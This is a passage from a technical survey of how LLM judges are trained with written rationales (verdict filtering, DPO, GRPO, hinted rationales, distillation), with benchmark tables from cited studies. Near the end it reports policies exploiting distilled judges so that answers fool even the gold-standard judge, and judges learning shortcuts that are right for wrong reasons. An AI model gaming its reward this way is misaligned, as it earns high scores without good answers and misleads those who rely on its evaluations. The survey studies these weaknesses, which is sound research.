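The sum runs over every possible rationale and verdict, and probabilities always add up to 1, so their total can't change. Splitting the expectation into right and wrong verdicts gives

E[ 1(v = v*) · ∇ log p(r,v|x) ] = − E[ 1(v ≠ v*) · ∇ log p(r,v|x) ]

At the start of training, raising the probability of rationales that pass the filter has the same expected effect as lowering the probability of those that fail. In expectation, the judge learns only from the difference between the two groups. But a judge fine-tuned on a limited sample of passing rationales also picks up the sample's other features, such as stock phrases and a preferred order of topics, most of which have nothing to do with the verdict. When two thirds of the rationales pass, the useful signal can be small compared with this noise.

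DPO compares a rationale that reached the right verdict with one that reached the wrong verdict on the same pair of responses, so much of what the rationales have in common cancels out. GRPO has a similar effect because it subtracts the group's average reward. None of this applies when another model wrote the rationales, as in the first round of the self-taught evaluator, because imitating unfamiliar text changes a judge even without a filter.

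In *Think-J*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) give the clearest comparison of these methods on the same data. They trained two small models on HelpSteer2-Preference and mixed 707 rationales from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, into every training set. They needed both a right and a wrong rationale for each pair of responses, so the judge wrote one, and a second model was given the opposite verdict and wrote a rationale defending it. The table gives RewardBench scores.

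| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8 | 77.4 |
| The 707 borrowed rationales only | 76.5 | 80.0 |
| Fine-tuning on rationales with right verdicts | 74.8 | 79.8 |
| DPO on right and wrong rationales | 81.2 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuning and DPO combined | 83.2 | 83.3 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 84.1 | 85.3 |
| Number-only reward model | 83.9 | 77.3 |

Adding thousands of rationales with correct verdicts to the 707 borrowed ones made both Llama and Qwen slightly worse. The same thing happened when Huang and colleagues used HH-RLHF as the training data, with Llama falling from 76.5 to 72.2 and Qwen from 80.0 to 79.7. Using the wrong rationales as negative examples raised Llama's score by 6 to 8 points over fine-tuning alone. They conclude that learning from negative examples is critical for modelling human preferences.

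The second model was given the verdict when it wrote some of these rationales, so the fine-tuning row isn't a pure test of training a judge on its own filtered rationales. An earlier version of the paper, *Think-J* (2025), reports a run that sampled both kinds of rationale instead of using the second model. It scored 81.2 with Llama and 81.7 with Qwen, so negatives appear to help even without hints.

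The Qwen column may be unreliable because its fine-tuning result matches, in every category, the result the paper gives elsewhere for a different reinforcement learning algorithm. This is probably a copying error, and it isn't clear which result is right. The whole comparison also depends on RewardBench, which is a problem given what happened to Saha and colleagues' 8B judge.

Training with negatives still judges rationales only by their verdicts, so it rewards lucky guesses. DPO also raises the probability of the right verdict along with the text before it, so some of the gain may come from learning which answers win, much as a number-only model does. On UltraFeedback, the DPO judge and the models without rationales were almost equally accurate, but the DPO judge did better on RewardBench. This suggests that writing rationales helps a judge apply what it has learned to unfamiliar pairs,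 but it doesn't show that the reasons it writes are the ones that matter.

### Filtering before reinforcement learning

By 2025, developers often used filtering to prepare judges for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's judge is a well-documented example. It writes a few principles for each request, uses them to critique each answer, and scores each answer from 1 to 10. The judge picks the answer with the highest score.

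Liu and colleagues started from the version of Gemma-2-27B that had not been trained to follow instructions. The first stage of training used about 1.07 million general instruction examples and 186,000 filtered rationales. A much larger model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote those rationales, three for each example, and some of its prompts included the label. The second stage used GRPO on 237,000 examples. The judge wrote four rationales per example, with a reward of 1 for a correct outcome and −1 for an incorrect one.

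They also trained versions with parts of the recipe left out. The average below covers RewardBench, PPE Correctness, and two other tests of agreement with preferences.

| Training | Average | RewardBench | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instruction data only | 66.1 | 81.5 | 57.8 |
| With filtered rationales | 68.8 | 84.5 | 59.6 |
| With reinforcement learning | 68.7 | 84.0 | 59.4 |
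| With both | 69.9 | 86.0 | 59.8 |

Either stage alone added a little under three points, and adding the other brought a little over one more, so the model seems to learn much the same thing from both. On PPE Correctness, the full recipe gained only two points and stayed well below the 66.7 scored by a model built from the same base that outputs only a number.

The advantage of reinforcement learning also depended on how the judge was used. The table shows results when the judge always writes the most probable next token. With one random sample, the judge trained only on filtered rationales averaged 67.8, and the judge also trained with reinforcement learning averaged 67.9. When each judge combined eight samples, the scores were 69.3 and 70.6. Reinforcement learning apparently made the combined samples more accurate without improving a typical single sample.

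Filtering did much better here than in *Think-J*, where it trailed reinforcement learning by more than nine points with Llama. The results aren't directly comparable, because Liu and colleagues dropped the examples that the model always got right and their rationales came from a far stronger writer. Still, the difference suggests that a weak result from a small judge's own rationales shouldn't count against every use of the filter.

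Whitehouse and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison between DPO and reinforcement learning because they used the same 22,000 pairs and base models as Saha and colleagues. Their 8B reinforcement-learning judge scored 85.7 on RewardBench, 59.2 on PPE Correctness and 42.0 on JudgeBench, compared with 83.0, 53.0 and 30.2 for the DPO judge in the earlier table. At 70B the gap was much smaller, with scores of 93.3, 72.9 and 60.0 for reinforcement learning and 93.8, 70.2 and 56.6 for DPO. Whitehouse and colleagues chose which version of their judge to keep by its RewardBench score, so the other two tests are fairer. Reinforcement learning scored higher than DPO on both of those tests at both sizes, and only the reinforcement-learning judge improved on the untrained 8B model.

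Two further projects provide less direct evidence. *JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on 100,000 examples labelled by GPT-4. On test data also labelled by GPT-4, the 3B judges trained each way agreed with the labels 83.6% and 83.7% of the time. On a test with human labels, the judge trained with reinforcement learning agreed 77.7% of the time and the fine-tuned judge 70.6%. But the fine-tuning data wasn't the judge's own filtered rationales, and the reward also depended on how close the judge's scores were to GPT-4's.

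Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) report in *GRAM-R²* that an 8B judge with rationales scored 85.7% on RM-Bench, against 79.2% for a verdict-only model trained on the same labelled data. The difference doesn't measure the effect of filtering, because a separate model that had seen the labels wrote those rationales, and the judge also trained on 1.5 million unlabelled examples.

### The missing comparison

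None of the three main experiments trained a judge on unfiltered rationales, so it is hard to know how much of any improvement came from the filter and how much came from practice at writing judgments.

The obvious test for the self-taught evaluator would be to train Llama on the same number of Mixtral's first-round rationales, chosen without regard to the verdict. If that judge scored 83, the filter would account for about one point of the first round's 8.5-point gain. If it scored 76, the filter would account for nearly all of the gain. Both outcomes seem possible, given how much the mathematics pairs improved Safety. Training a verdict-only model on the same constructed pairs would also help, by showing how accurate a judge can become from the labels alone, without writing rationales.

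It is just as unclear whether filtering made DeepSeek's judge more accurate. Liu and colleagues describe the first stage of training mainly as a way to teach the model the right format for its principles and critiques. A base model with no practice at this would presumably improve after seeing 186,000 examples, even if a third of them ended in the wrong verdict. In Mahan and colleagues' experiment, the judge already knew the format and wrote its own training text, so it couldn't improve by learning the format or by learning from text written elsewhere. Filtering alone brought almost no improvement there on UltraFeedback.

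## What if the model sees the verdict first?

A verdict filter keeps nothing from a pair that the judge gets wrong every time. Random guessing rarely causes this, but a consistent mistake does. If a judge always prefers the better-formatted answer, then when that answer is the worse one, all fifteen of its rationales will favour it and the filter will delete them all. The judge then learns nothing from the pairs where it most needs correcting. When Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek's judge, on some examples the model hardly ever reached the right verdict in the few samples they allowed, so they put the correct verdict in the prompt and asked for a rationale anyway.

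### Showing the answer, then deleting it

The technique comes from Zelikman and colleagues, who called it "rationalization". Their loop stalled once the model stopped solving new training questions, so they let it retry each failed question with the word "CORRECT" next to the right choice. The model still wrote a rationale and an answer, and they kept the text if the answer was right. They then deleted the hint from the prompt and fine-tuned the model on the text as if the model had written it without the hint.

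Hints raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 68.8% to 72.5%. They made little difference on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, where accuracy went from 10.1% to 10.7%. Hints yielded usable rationales for only 0.5% of the GSM8K training questions, apparently because the small model could rarely write working that ended in the right number, even when it was given that number. In arithmetic, hints mainly sped up learning, because the model could learn sums of several lengths at once instead of having to master one length before making progress on the next.

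Deleting the hint matters because the model can learn to rely on it. In some runs, Zelikman and colleagues left hints in part of the training data so that the model wouldn't forget how to use them, and it learned that the hinted choice was always right. One question asks where Billy might have been while waiting for his wife to arrive from France. The model's rationale includes the point that people wait for flights at airports, but concludes that "the answer is train station". This was the labelled answer, so the rationale would pass a verdict filter.

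### Why hinted rationales pass the filter

A judge can pass the filter even more easily than a model solving word problems, because its verdict can be a single letter, which the prompt already contains. In the earlier formula, p(v*|r,x) is now close to 1 for every rationale, sound or not, so filtering hardly changes the proportion of unsound ones. If 40% of the hinted rationales are unsound, about 40% of those that pass the filter will be too, compared with 26% in the earlier example.

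Hints also remove the filter's protection against wrong labels. The filter drops most mislabelled pairs when the model samples one rationale per pair without a hint, but with a hint it keeps nearly all of them, each with a rationale that argues for the worse answer.

Models can usually argue for whichever verdict they are given, since most answers have something to praise. In the example of the failed presentation, a model told that the colder answer, B, won could write that B explains why people freeze on stage, while A offers only generic tips. Huang and colleagues used this ability in *Think-J* to get opposing rationales for each pair of answers.

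### Good on familiar pairs, bad on others

Mahan and colleagues tested hinted rationales alongside their other methods. They prompted the writer to be an impartial judge, "as objective as possible", and to explain why response A was better than response B, or the reverse, depending on the label. They didn't ask for a verdict in the prompt, so they presumably attached the label to the end of each text without filtering. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the resulting 8B judge over three rounds, with 32 votes.

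| Training data | Test | Untrained | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, held out | 67.8 | 73.1 | 73.6 | 73.2 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench | 75.2 or 77.8 | 75.8 | 71.9 | 69.5 |
| UltraInteract | UltraInteract, held out | 68.8 | 85.1 | 88.6 | 90.8 |
| UltraInteract | RewardBench | 75.2 or 77.8 | 68.6 | 61.4 | 58.2 |

On held-out pairs from its own training dataset, this judge did about as well as the DPO judge, the best of those that wrote rationales. But on RewardBench it got worse with every round. After three rounds on UltraInteract it was only eight points above guessing, while the judge fine-tuned on its own filtered rationales scored 72.0% there. The held-out results alone would have made hints look very effective.

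### Unfamiliar text or backward arguments?

Mahan and colleagues suspect that the problem is off-policy text, meaning text that the judge wouldn't have written itself. A hint makes text off-policy even when the same model writes it. If they're right, the judge can learn to write such rationales for pairs like those in training, but on unfamiliar pairs it writes something different from what it was trained on, and its verdicts become less accurate.

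One of their other experiments partly supports this. They fine-tuned the same model on rationales from GPT-4, filtered by verdict and apparently written without hints, and its RewardBench accuracy fell to 69.6% after one round. So off-policy text can reduce accuracy even without a hint. But accuracy on UltraFeedback also fell, to 62.9%, whereas hinted rationales raised it to 73%. Off-policy text alone therefore doesn't explain why hinted rationales improved accuracy on familiar pairs but reduced it elsewhere.

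A rival explanation is that the hinted rationales taught the judge to pick a verdict first and then argue for it. A model asked to explain why B is better would naturally start by saying that B is better. A judge that imitates such text has to pick a winner in its first sentence, before it has examined anything, and the rest of its rationale can only defend that choice. It may pick well on pairs like those in training, because it has learned which answers tend to win there, but its first impression is less reliable on other pairs, and the rationale does nothing to correct it.

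The voting results fit this account. Taking 32 votes helps only if a judge's samples sometimes disagree. After three rounds on UltraInteract, voting raised the DPO judge's accuracy by almost five points on both UltraInteract and RewardBench. For the judge trained on hinted rationales, it added 0.4 points on UltraInteract and nothing on RewardBench, which suggests that this judge's verdict hardly depended on which rationale it wrote. The pattern is weaker after training on UltraFeedback, where voting still added about two points on each test for the judge trained on hinted rationales.

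Another possible explanation is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model. It was 20 times higher for the hinted rationales than for the filtered ones. That alone could make a model fit its training pairs closely, lose other skills and give the same verdict every time.

A better experiment would use one learning rate throughout. Researchers could then keep only the hinted rationales to which the untrained judge, without the hint, assigns about the same probability as its own. Training on these should restore most of the lost accuracy on RewardBench if the problem is unfamiliar text, but the loss should remain if the problem is backward argument, since a rationale can be in the judge's usual style and still start from its conclusion. Researchers could also cut the trained judge's rationales short and ask for a verdict at once, which should be the same after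 one sentence as after ten if the judge argues backwards.

### Hints that helped

Liu and colleagues took one hinted sample per example and rejected it only if the outcome was still wrong. They noticed that the model sometimes took shortcuts in hinted critiques, especially on reasoning tasks. One would expect this on such tasks, because a model that has been given the correct verdict can state it without checking the calculation.

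The hinted critiques still helped. In the first training stage, they raised the judge's average by 1.3 points on their own, compared with 1.9 for unhinted critiques alone and 2.7 for both together. Liu and colleagues suggest that the shortcuts may explain why the unhinted critiques helped more. But they also took three unhinted samples per example and only one hinted sample, so the amounts of data probably differed.

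Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RationalRewards*, report a much larger benefit for a judge of generated images. They gave a 32-billion-parameter teacher model about 80,000 image pairs with preference labels and had it write a rationale for each pair. Then they showed the teacher each pair and its rationale without the label, and asked which image people had preferred. Its answer matched the label for about 72% of the rationales. They trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on those rationales, again without the label in the prompt.

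For comparison, they trained the same small model on an equal amount of text written by the teacher without hints. The table shows accuracy on two of their five tests, one for images made from text and one for edited images.

| Judge | Multimodal RewardBench 2, text to image | GenAI-Bench, editing |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, untrained | 59.4 | 50.1 |
| 8B, teacher's rationales without hints | 57.4 | 62.8 |
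| 8B, hinted and checked rationales | 64.2 | 80.1 |
| The 32B teacher itself | 64.1 | 76.3 |

The judge trained on hinted rationales beat the untrained model on all five tests, so training on hinted rationales or another model's text doesn't necessarily make a judge worse on pairs from outside its training data. But comparing it with the judge trained without hints doesn't isolate the effect of the hint, because the unhinted judge apparently learned from all the teacher's verdicts, including wrong ones, while the hinted judge's training used 80,000 labels. A fairer comparison would be with a judge trained on unhinted rationales filtered by correct verdicts, since the filter also uses the labels.

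Their check still improves on an ordinary filter, because the teacher can't copy a label it doesn't see. But the check can be fooled in other ways. The rationales name a winner on each of four aspects, such as visual quality. Unless the researchers removed those lines, the teacher could often recover the label by counting winners without looking at the images.

### Giving the writer evidence

A hint can also contain something to reason from. For judging mathematics, Zhang and colleagues used reference solutions, each a different solution to the same problem that reached the correct final answer. The model writing the rationale had to go through the solution being judged step by step, use the reference to find any mistake, and end with yes or no. Zhang and colleagues kept rationales with the right verdict and removed the reference solution before training. Because the automatic answer checker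 sometimes makes mistakes, they also dropped all the rationales for a solution unless more than half agreed with the checker.

The reference solution reveals the verdict too, since a writer can compare the two final answers without checking the steps. But it also helps the writer find the step that went wrong, which a label alone doesn't.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on GSM8K by having Gemini 1.0 Pro write 16 solutions to each problem and letting the judge choose one. A 7B judge trained on reference-guided rationales chose a correct solution for 91.7% of problems, compared with 87.8% for one trained on rationales written without a reference. The reference-guided rationales therefore reduced failures by about a third.

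Their best results came from a 9B judge. Gemini solved 73% of GSM8K problems with a single attempt and 93.4% when this judge picked from 16 attempts. On MATH, which contains much harder competition problems, the share rose from 28% to 44.6% when the judge picked from 32, although it had trained only on school problems. These figures count solved problems, not correct verdicts, and the gains come partly from having several attempts to choose from. Still, the judge's skill carried over to harder problems, whereas the judges that Mahan and colleagues trained on hinted rationales lost accuracy outside their training data.

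An example from the GSM8K test suggests why. Carol spends 4 hours writing a song, half as long recording it and 90 minutes editing it, and the problem is to find what percentage of her time she spent editing. The solution divides 90 by 7.5 and answers 12%. The trained judge no longer has a reference, but it writes its own "Expected Answer" after each step. At the last step it calculates 1.5 / 7.5 = 20% and correctly rejects the solution. It also wrongly faults the previous step for not converting minutes to hours, which that step had done. Despite this error, the judge has learned a procedure that it can carry out without a reference, as long as it can do the arithmetic.

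### When is hindsight legitimate?

If a hint leads a model to a real flaw that settles which answer is better, the resulting rationale is as sound as one written without the hint. For example, dividing minutes by hours is a mistake regardless of how the model came to notice it.

Hindsight can distort a rationale made up entirely of true claims, however. A writer who knows which answer lost may list three real flaws in it and overlook a worse one in the winner. A rationale may also depend on something that the judge had no way of working out from the answers. Wang and colleagues, in *RationalRewards*, build their method on an inequality that helps with this second problem. Write q(r|x,v*) for the distribution of hinted rationales:

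log p(v*|x) ≥ E_q[ log p(v*|r,x) ] − KL( q(r|x,v*) ‖ p(r|x) )

The left side measures how much probability the judge gives the label. The first term on the right is high when the hinted rationales lead to the label. The KL term (Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ) is large when the judge would be unlikely to write those rationales without the hint. The two sides are equal when the hinted rationales follow the same distribution as the rationales that pass a verdict filter. In theory, then, a hint quickly produces the rationales that filtering would eventually find, but a judge asked to defend a verdict can write quite different text from one that reached it without a hint.

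Fine-tuning reduces the KL term by teaching the judge to write what the hinted writer wrote. How far the term can fall depends on the pair of answers. If the losing explanation of Schrödinger's cat says "entanglement" where it should say "superposition", the error is visible in the answer, and a judge that knows some physics can learn to look for such errors. If the two answers are equally good and an annotator chose between them more or less at random, the hinted writer will still find a reason for the winner. The judge can't tell from the answers which one won, so it learns to write confident rationales for guesses.

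A developer could look for such cases by reversing the hint and asking the writer to defend the losing answer. A second model that can't see the label could then compare the two rationales, perhaps with a check like that of Sun and colleagues, who assess whether a rationale is valid and supports its verdict without using a reference explanation. If the rationales look equally good, the pair probably shouldn't be used to teach reasons. The rationales for Carol's song wouldn't look equally good, because defending the answer of 12% would require defending the division of minutes by hours.

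## Is it better to copy a stronger model's rationales?

A developer can train a judge on rationales written by a stronger model instead of on the judge's own. This is a form of distillation, in which a smaller model (the student) learns to imitate a larger one (the teacher). Usually, the teacher judges each pair without seeing the label, and the student trains only on the rationales whose verdicts match the label.

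Suppose that 85% of the teacher's rationales are sound, compared with 60% of the student's own. As before, sound rationales reach the right verdict 95% of the time, and unsound ones do so half the time, by chance. After filtering, 8.5% of the teacher's rationales are unsound, compared with 26% of the student's. Most of that improvement comes from the teacher writing better rationales, since only 15% of them were unsound before filtering. The benefit is largest on hard pairs. If only 10% of the student's rationales are sound on those pairs, 83% of the ones that pass the filter are unsound. If 60% of the teacher's rationales are sound on the same pairs, that figure drops to 26%.

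The filter still can't detect bad reasons, though, and it removes few rationales that rely on a shortcut that usually works. A strong model probably guesses less often than a weak one, so a larger share of its remaining errors may come from such shortcuts, which the student copies.

*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that filtering can also make a teacher's flawed shortcut look more reliable than it is. Suppose a teacher is right on 75% of pairs, and the shortcut gives the wrong verdict on 2% of those and on 34% of the pairs the teacher gets wrong. The shortcut then fails on 10% of all pairs. But the filter removes the pairs the teacher got wrong, so the shortcut fails on only 2% of the student's training data. Imitating that data puts little pressure on the student to drop the shortcut, whereas reinforcement learning on all the pairs puts five times as much.

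The dataset can also contain shortcuts. Chen and colleagues found that in about 30% of Skywork Reward Preference 80K, a popular preference dataset, the losing answers consistently contained a stray formatting marker that the winning answers lacked, and they removed these pairs before training. A teacher could write a sensible rationale for such a pair while the student learned to get the verdict from the marker.

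### One student, three writers

Mahan and colleagues trained their 8B judge on filtered rationales from the judge itself, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4. The table gives accuracy with 32 votes on held-out UltraFeedback pairs (UF) and RewardBench (RB). The untrained judge scored 67.8 on UF, and 75.2 or 77.8 on RB.

| Writer in round 1 | UF, round 1 | UF, round 2 | UF, round 3 | RB, round 1 | RB, round 2 | RB, round 3 |
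|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 8B judge itself | 68.6 | 67.7 | 67.4 | 77.3 | 77.6 | 77.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70.5 | 70.1 | 69.6 | 77.1 | 68.8 | 63.4 |
| GPT-4 | 62.9 | 68.6 | 71.7 | 69.6 | 75.6 | 78.3 |

The outside writers supplied rationales only in round 1. In rounds 2 and 3, every judge trained on rationales that it had written itself.

Round 1 therefore compares the rationale writers directly. Training on Llama-70B's rationales made the judge two points more accurate on UltraFeedback than training on its own rationales, but no more accurate on RewardBench. GPT-4's rationales lowered accuracy on both tests, so they were not a better source for this judge even though GPT-4 is a stronger model.

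Two rounds of training on its own rationales then brought the GPT-4 judge to 71.7 and 78.3, slightly above the judge that had never seen GPT-4's text. Another judge, trained only on GPT-4's rationales, scored 62.6 and 70.5, so training on more of GPT-4's text did not work as well as training on the student's own. Perhaps the student could use what it learned from GPT-4's rationales only after it went back to writing in its own way.

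The Llama-70B judge's drop on RewardBench is harder to explain. It scored 77.1 after copying the larger model, then lost nearly 14 points while training on its own rationales. Off-policy text can't be the direct cause, because the drop came during on-policy training. Its UltraFeedback score barely moved, which resembles what happened with hinted rationales. Mahan and colleagues mention the weaker generalization but don't explain it, and they give only one result per setting. Repeating the run with a different random seed would be the first check.

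Other student models have gained a lot from off-policy rationales. In *ReasonGRM*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on verdicts to train the reasoning model QwQ-32B as a judge, then had it write rationales for the Skywork pairs. They fine-tuned three smaller models on rationales chosen at random from those with correct verdicts. On RewardBench, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 71.3 to 81.9, Qwen2.5-7B from 79.8 to 84.1, and Qwen2.5-14B from 82.3 to 88.8.

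So the same small Llama model can do badly with one teacher and well with another. The training pairs differed, and QwQ had been trained to judge before it wrote any rationales, but nobody has varied these factors one at a time. These gains are also only on RewardBench, and Saha and colleagues' 8B judge improved on that benchmark while getting slightly worse at recognizing correct answers.

Chen and colleagues also tried choosing the best correct rationale instead of a random one. They multiplied the average probability that the teacher gave to the rationale's tokens by the average for the verdict's tokens, and kept the rationale with the highest score. This added 0.3 to 0.8 points. A small gain is unsurprising, because a fluent rationale can still be false. The score also measures how probable the rationale is for the teacher, while the problem with GPT-4's rationales may have been that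 they were improbable for the student.

### Having the student write and the teacher correct

A student that trains only on a teacher's text gets no training in recovering from its own mistakes. When it writes a sentence the teacher wouldn't have written, it has to continue from a point its training didn't cover. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the training text. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) reports that earlier studies found this faster and more effective than training on the teacher's text, although those studies weren't about judges.

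*RM-OPD* (2026) applies the method to judges. The student writes a rationale and verdict, j, for a pair x. A frozen teacher then reads the same text and, at each token, gives its own probabilities for what should come next. Training reduces the expected gap between the two:

E[ Σₜ D( student(·|x, j₁…jₜ₋₁), teacher(·|x, j₁…jₜ₋₁) ) ]

Here D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and the average is over text that the student writes.

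This signal covers the whole rationale, unlike a verdict filter. In the example of the failed presentation, suppose the student praises answer A's bullets at a point where the teacher would almost certainly have mentioned empathy. Training makes the remark about bullets less likely, even though it leads to the right verdict. But the formula contains no label, so if the teacher also favors bullets, the student learns to favor them whether or not the better answer uses them. The method also normally needs the teacher's token probabilities, which are easiest to get from open-weight models.

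If the teacher writes the text, a developer could check whether it suits the student. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) does this for models that solve problems. It reveals part of a teacher's correct solution, has the student continue it, and records how often the student reaches the right answer. This check would be less informative for a judge, because a student that understood nothing of the teacher's rationale would still guess the right verdict half the time.

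### What copying adds to reinforcement learning

The *RM-R1* judges first copy a teacher's rationales and then train with reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write rationales for just under 9,000 pairs, about 12% of their data. Around a quarter reached the wrong verdict, mostly on harder chat questions. For these, they gave OpenAI's o3 the faulty rationale and the correct verdict and had it write a new rationale, so about a quarter of the training rationales were hinted. This kept the pairs Claude misjudged, which an ordinary filter would have removed. They used Claude first because it seemed more careful about safety, while o3 handled hard questions better but put too much weight on helpfulness.

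The student first decides whether a request is about chat or reasoning. For chat, it writes a rubric (a weighted list of criteria) and compares the answers against it. For reasoning, it solves the problem itself before looking for mistakes in the answers. After distillation, it trains with GRPO on about 64,000 more pairs, with a reward of 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

The table shows results for a 32B student, Qwen-2.5. RMB is a benchmark that covers helpfulness and harmlessness in 49 kinds of real-world scenario.

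| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.8 | – | – |
| Verdicts without rationales, 9,000 pairs | 88.8 | 74.8 | 66.9 |
| Distillation, 9,000 pairs | 89.0 | 76.3 | 72.0 |
| Distillation, then verdicts without rationales | 91.2 | 76.7 | 65.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 90.8 | – | – |
| Distillation, then reinforcement learning | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 |

On RewardBench, the teacher's rationales seem to make little difference. Distillation did no better than training on the verdicts alone for the same pairs, and adding it before reinforcement learning raised the score by only 0.6 points, about one standard error on a test of this size. Accuracy on the reasoning category fell slightly, from 96.3 to 95.2. These figures only weakly support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient.

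The RMB results support copying more strongly. Distillation scored five points higher there than training on verdicts alone with the same pairs, but the student lost the whole advantage when it was then trained on verdicts without rationales. The ablation covers only RewardBench, so it doesn't show how well reinforcement learning alone does on RMB. Distillation also made reinforcement learning more stable in a 14B version, where the reward rose steadily with distillation but dropped sharply near the end without it.

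None of these versions was trained on the student's own filtered rationales, so the experiment can't show whether Claude and o3 were better sources than the student would have been.

### Can the judge train another model?

A judge that scores well on a fixed test may still be a poor reward for a policy, because the policy keeps changing its answers to get higher scores. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, as the gold-standard judge and treated its scores, from 0 to 9, as the truth. They then trained smaller Qwen3 judges on about 164,000 examples to predict those scores.

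Some of the small judges learned to output only a score. Others first imitated the gold-standard judge's full reasoning and then trained with GRPO, using a reward of 1 − (ŝ − s)²/81, where s is the gold-standard score and ŝ is the predicted score. A third group trained only with GRPO. The imitation needed no verdict filter, because the gold-standard judge's own score was the label.

Liu and colleagues then used the judges to train policies for up to 1,200 steps and had the gold-standard judge score the policies' answers to 1,000 new requests. In the table, agreement measures how closely a small judge matched the gold-standard judge on a fixed set of answers. It is 100 for a perfect match and about 0 for a judge that does no better than chance.

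| Small judge | Agreement | Did the gold-standard judge end up rating its policies highly? |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | No |
| 4B, distillation and reinforcement learning | 85.9 | Yes |
| 8B, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | No |
| 8B, distillation and reinforcement learning | 89.3 | Yes |
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | No |
| 14B, score only, with the gold-standard judge's rubrics | 89.7 | No |

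The two 4B judges differed by less than one point in agreement, yet only the distilled one was useful for training. The 14B judge with rubrics had the highest agreement and still failed, so a list of the teacher's criteria couldn't replace examples of how it applied them. Policies trained with the failed judges earned nearly the maximum reward from those judges but did badly with the gold-standard judge. Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold-standard judge's reasoning was essential.

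Judges that reasoned at greater length also did better. Further 8B judges were distilled from shorter versions of the teacher's reasoning, using only examples where the short version led to the same decision as the long one. Agreement was 79.9 for judges that wrote about 43 tokens, 86.0 for those that wrote about 200, and 89.3 for those that wrote about 980. The longest reasoning also gave the best policies on average. All the examples in the two shorter sets had passed a verdict filter, so the difference probably lay in what the reasoning contained, although the set with the shortest reasoning was also about a quarter smaller.

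Even so, the policies learned to exploit the distilled judges in ways that also fooled the gold-standard judge, so their high scores don't mean that their answers were good. A student that copies its teacher's reasoning may become a better substitute for the teacher, including its weaknesses, without becoming a better evaluator. We also can't tell from this experiment whether the reasoning had to come from the gold-standard judge, since the distilled judges had no other teacher. Distilling a different strong model's reasoning while keeping the same gold-standard scores would help to answer that.

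### Style or skill?

When a stronger model criticizes an answer for exceeding a word limit, it may have counted the words, but a weaker model trained to copy that criticism may learn only that such criticisms tend to go with losing answers.

In an example from *RM-R1*, a user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. Answer A lists eleven symptoms without explaining them, and answer B explains seven. A 14B judge trained only with reinforcement learning gives relevance the most weight in its rubric, includes no criterion for accuracy, and picks A for being comprehensive and clearly organized. The judge also trained with distillation puts accuracy first, flags "painful red or yellow skin lesions" and "vision loss" as not typical of the disease, and picks B. Chen and colleagues credit distillation for the better rubric.

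The rubric is better, but the judge doesn't apply it very well. Vision problems are a recognized complication of sickle-cell disease. B's claim about dark patches on the hands and feet is more doubtful, yet the judge doesn't question it. The judge also never mentions that A leaves out attacks of pain, the best-known symptom, which would have been a strong reason to prefer B. The student has learned to put accuracy first in a medical question, but it lacks the medical knowledge to check accuracy. A developer could test this by replacing "vision loss" with an undisputed symptom and seeing whether the judge still finds A inaccurate.

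Knowledge and problem-solving ability seem to help where judging depends on them. Chen and colleagues also built a 32B judge from a model that had already been trained on about 800,000 examples distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They trained it with reinforcement learning on verdicts, without rationales from Claude or o3. On RM-Bench, it scored 91.8% in mathematics and 74.1% in code, compared with 80.2% and 66.8% for the judge that had copied rationales. It scored slightly lower on chat (74.2% against 75.3%) and three points lower on RMB. Copying a strong model's general reasoning may therefore improve the judging of mathematics more than copying its rationales for verdicts.

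Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, give the student a way to carry out some of the checks. Their teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, writes a rubric after seeing only the request. It then scores each answer separately and can run a short Python program when a criterion requires counting or arithmetic. Liu and Wang use the labels only as a filter, which 73% of 41,388 pairs passed. A 4B student trained on the results improved from 57.0% to 68.1% on average across eleven sets of test pairs, compared with the teacher's 71.7%.

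One test request requires the letter p to appear at least 15 times. Answer A has 16 and answer B has 13. The student ran a program to count the p's and picked A in all six attempts. An 8B judge from earlier work had written the same rule but had no reliable way to check it. It judged by reading and picked B every time.

Liu and Wang also compared the student's rubrics with rubrics written by experts. They used F1, a score from 0 to 100 that is high only if the student includes most of the experts' criteria and adds few others. The student scored 32.1 on chat requests, compared with 23.6 for the 8B judge, and 46.3 on requests with detailed instructions, compared with 34.9. The comparison leaves out the untrained 4B model, so it doesn't show how much learning from the teacher raised the student's scores.

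They then trained the part of the student that writes rubrics with reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever the resulting verdict was right. Average accuracy rose by one point, to 69.1%, but F1 fell to 27.0 on chat and 38.1 on detailed instructions. In the rubrics, general qualities such as accuracy replaced specific requirements such as writing entirely in Spanish. Two answers often tie on a yes-or-no requirement, and a tie earned no reward. A graded quality nearly always separates them, so the student learned to write criteria that produced a winner, even when they matched the experts' criteria less well.

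## How often are judges right for the wrong reasons?

In Liu and Wang's experiment, training on verdicts made the judge slightly more accurate while its criteria drifted away from the experts'. Three projects from early 2026 looked for a similar gap in rationales. Each had judges write rationales for labelled pairs and compared those rationales with a reference from human annotators or a strong model.

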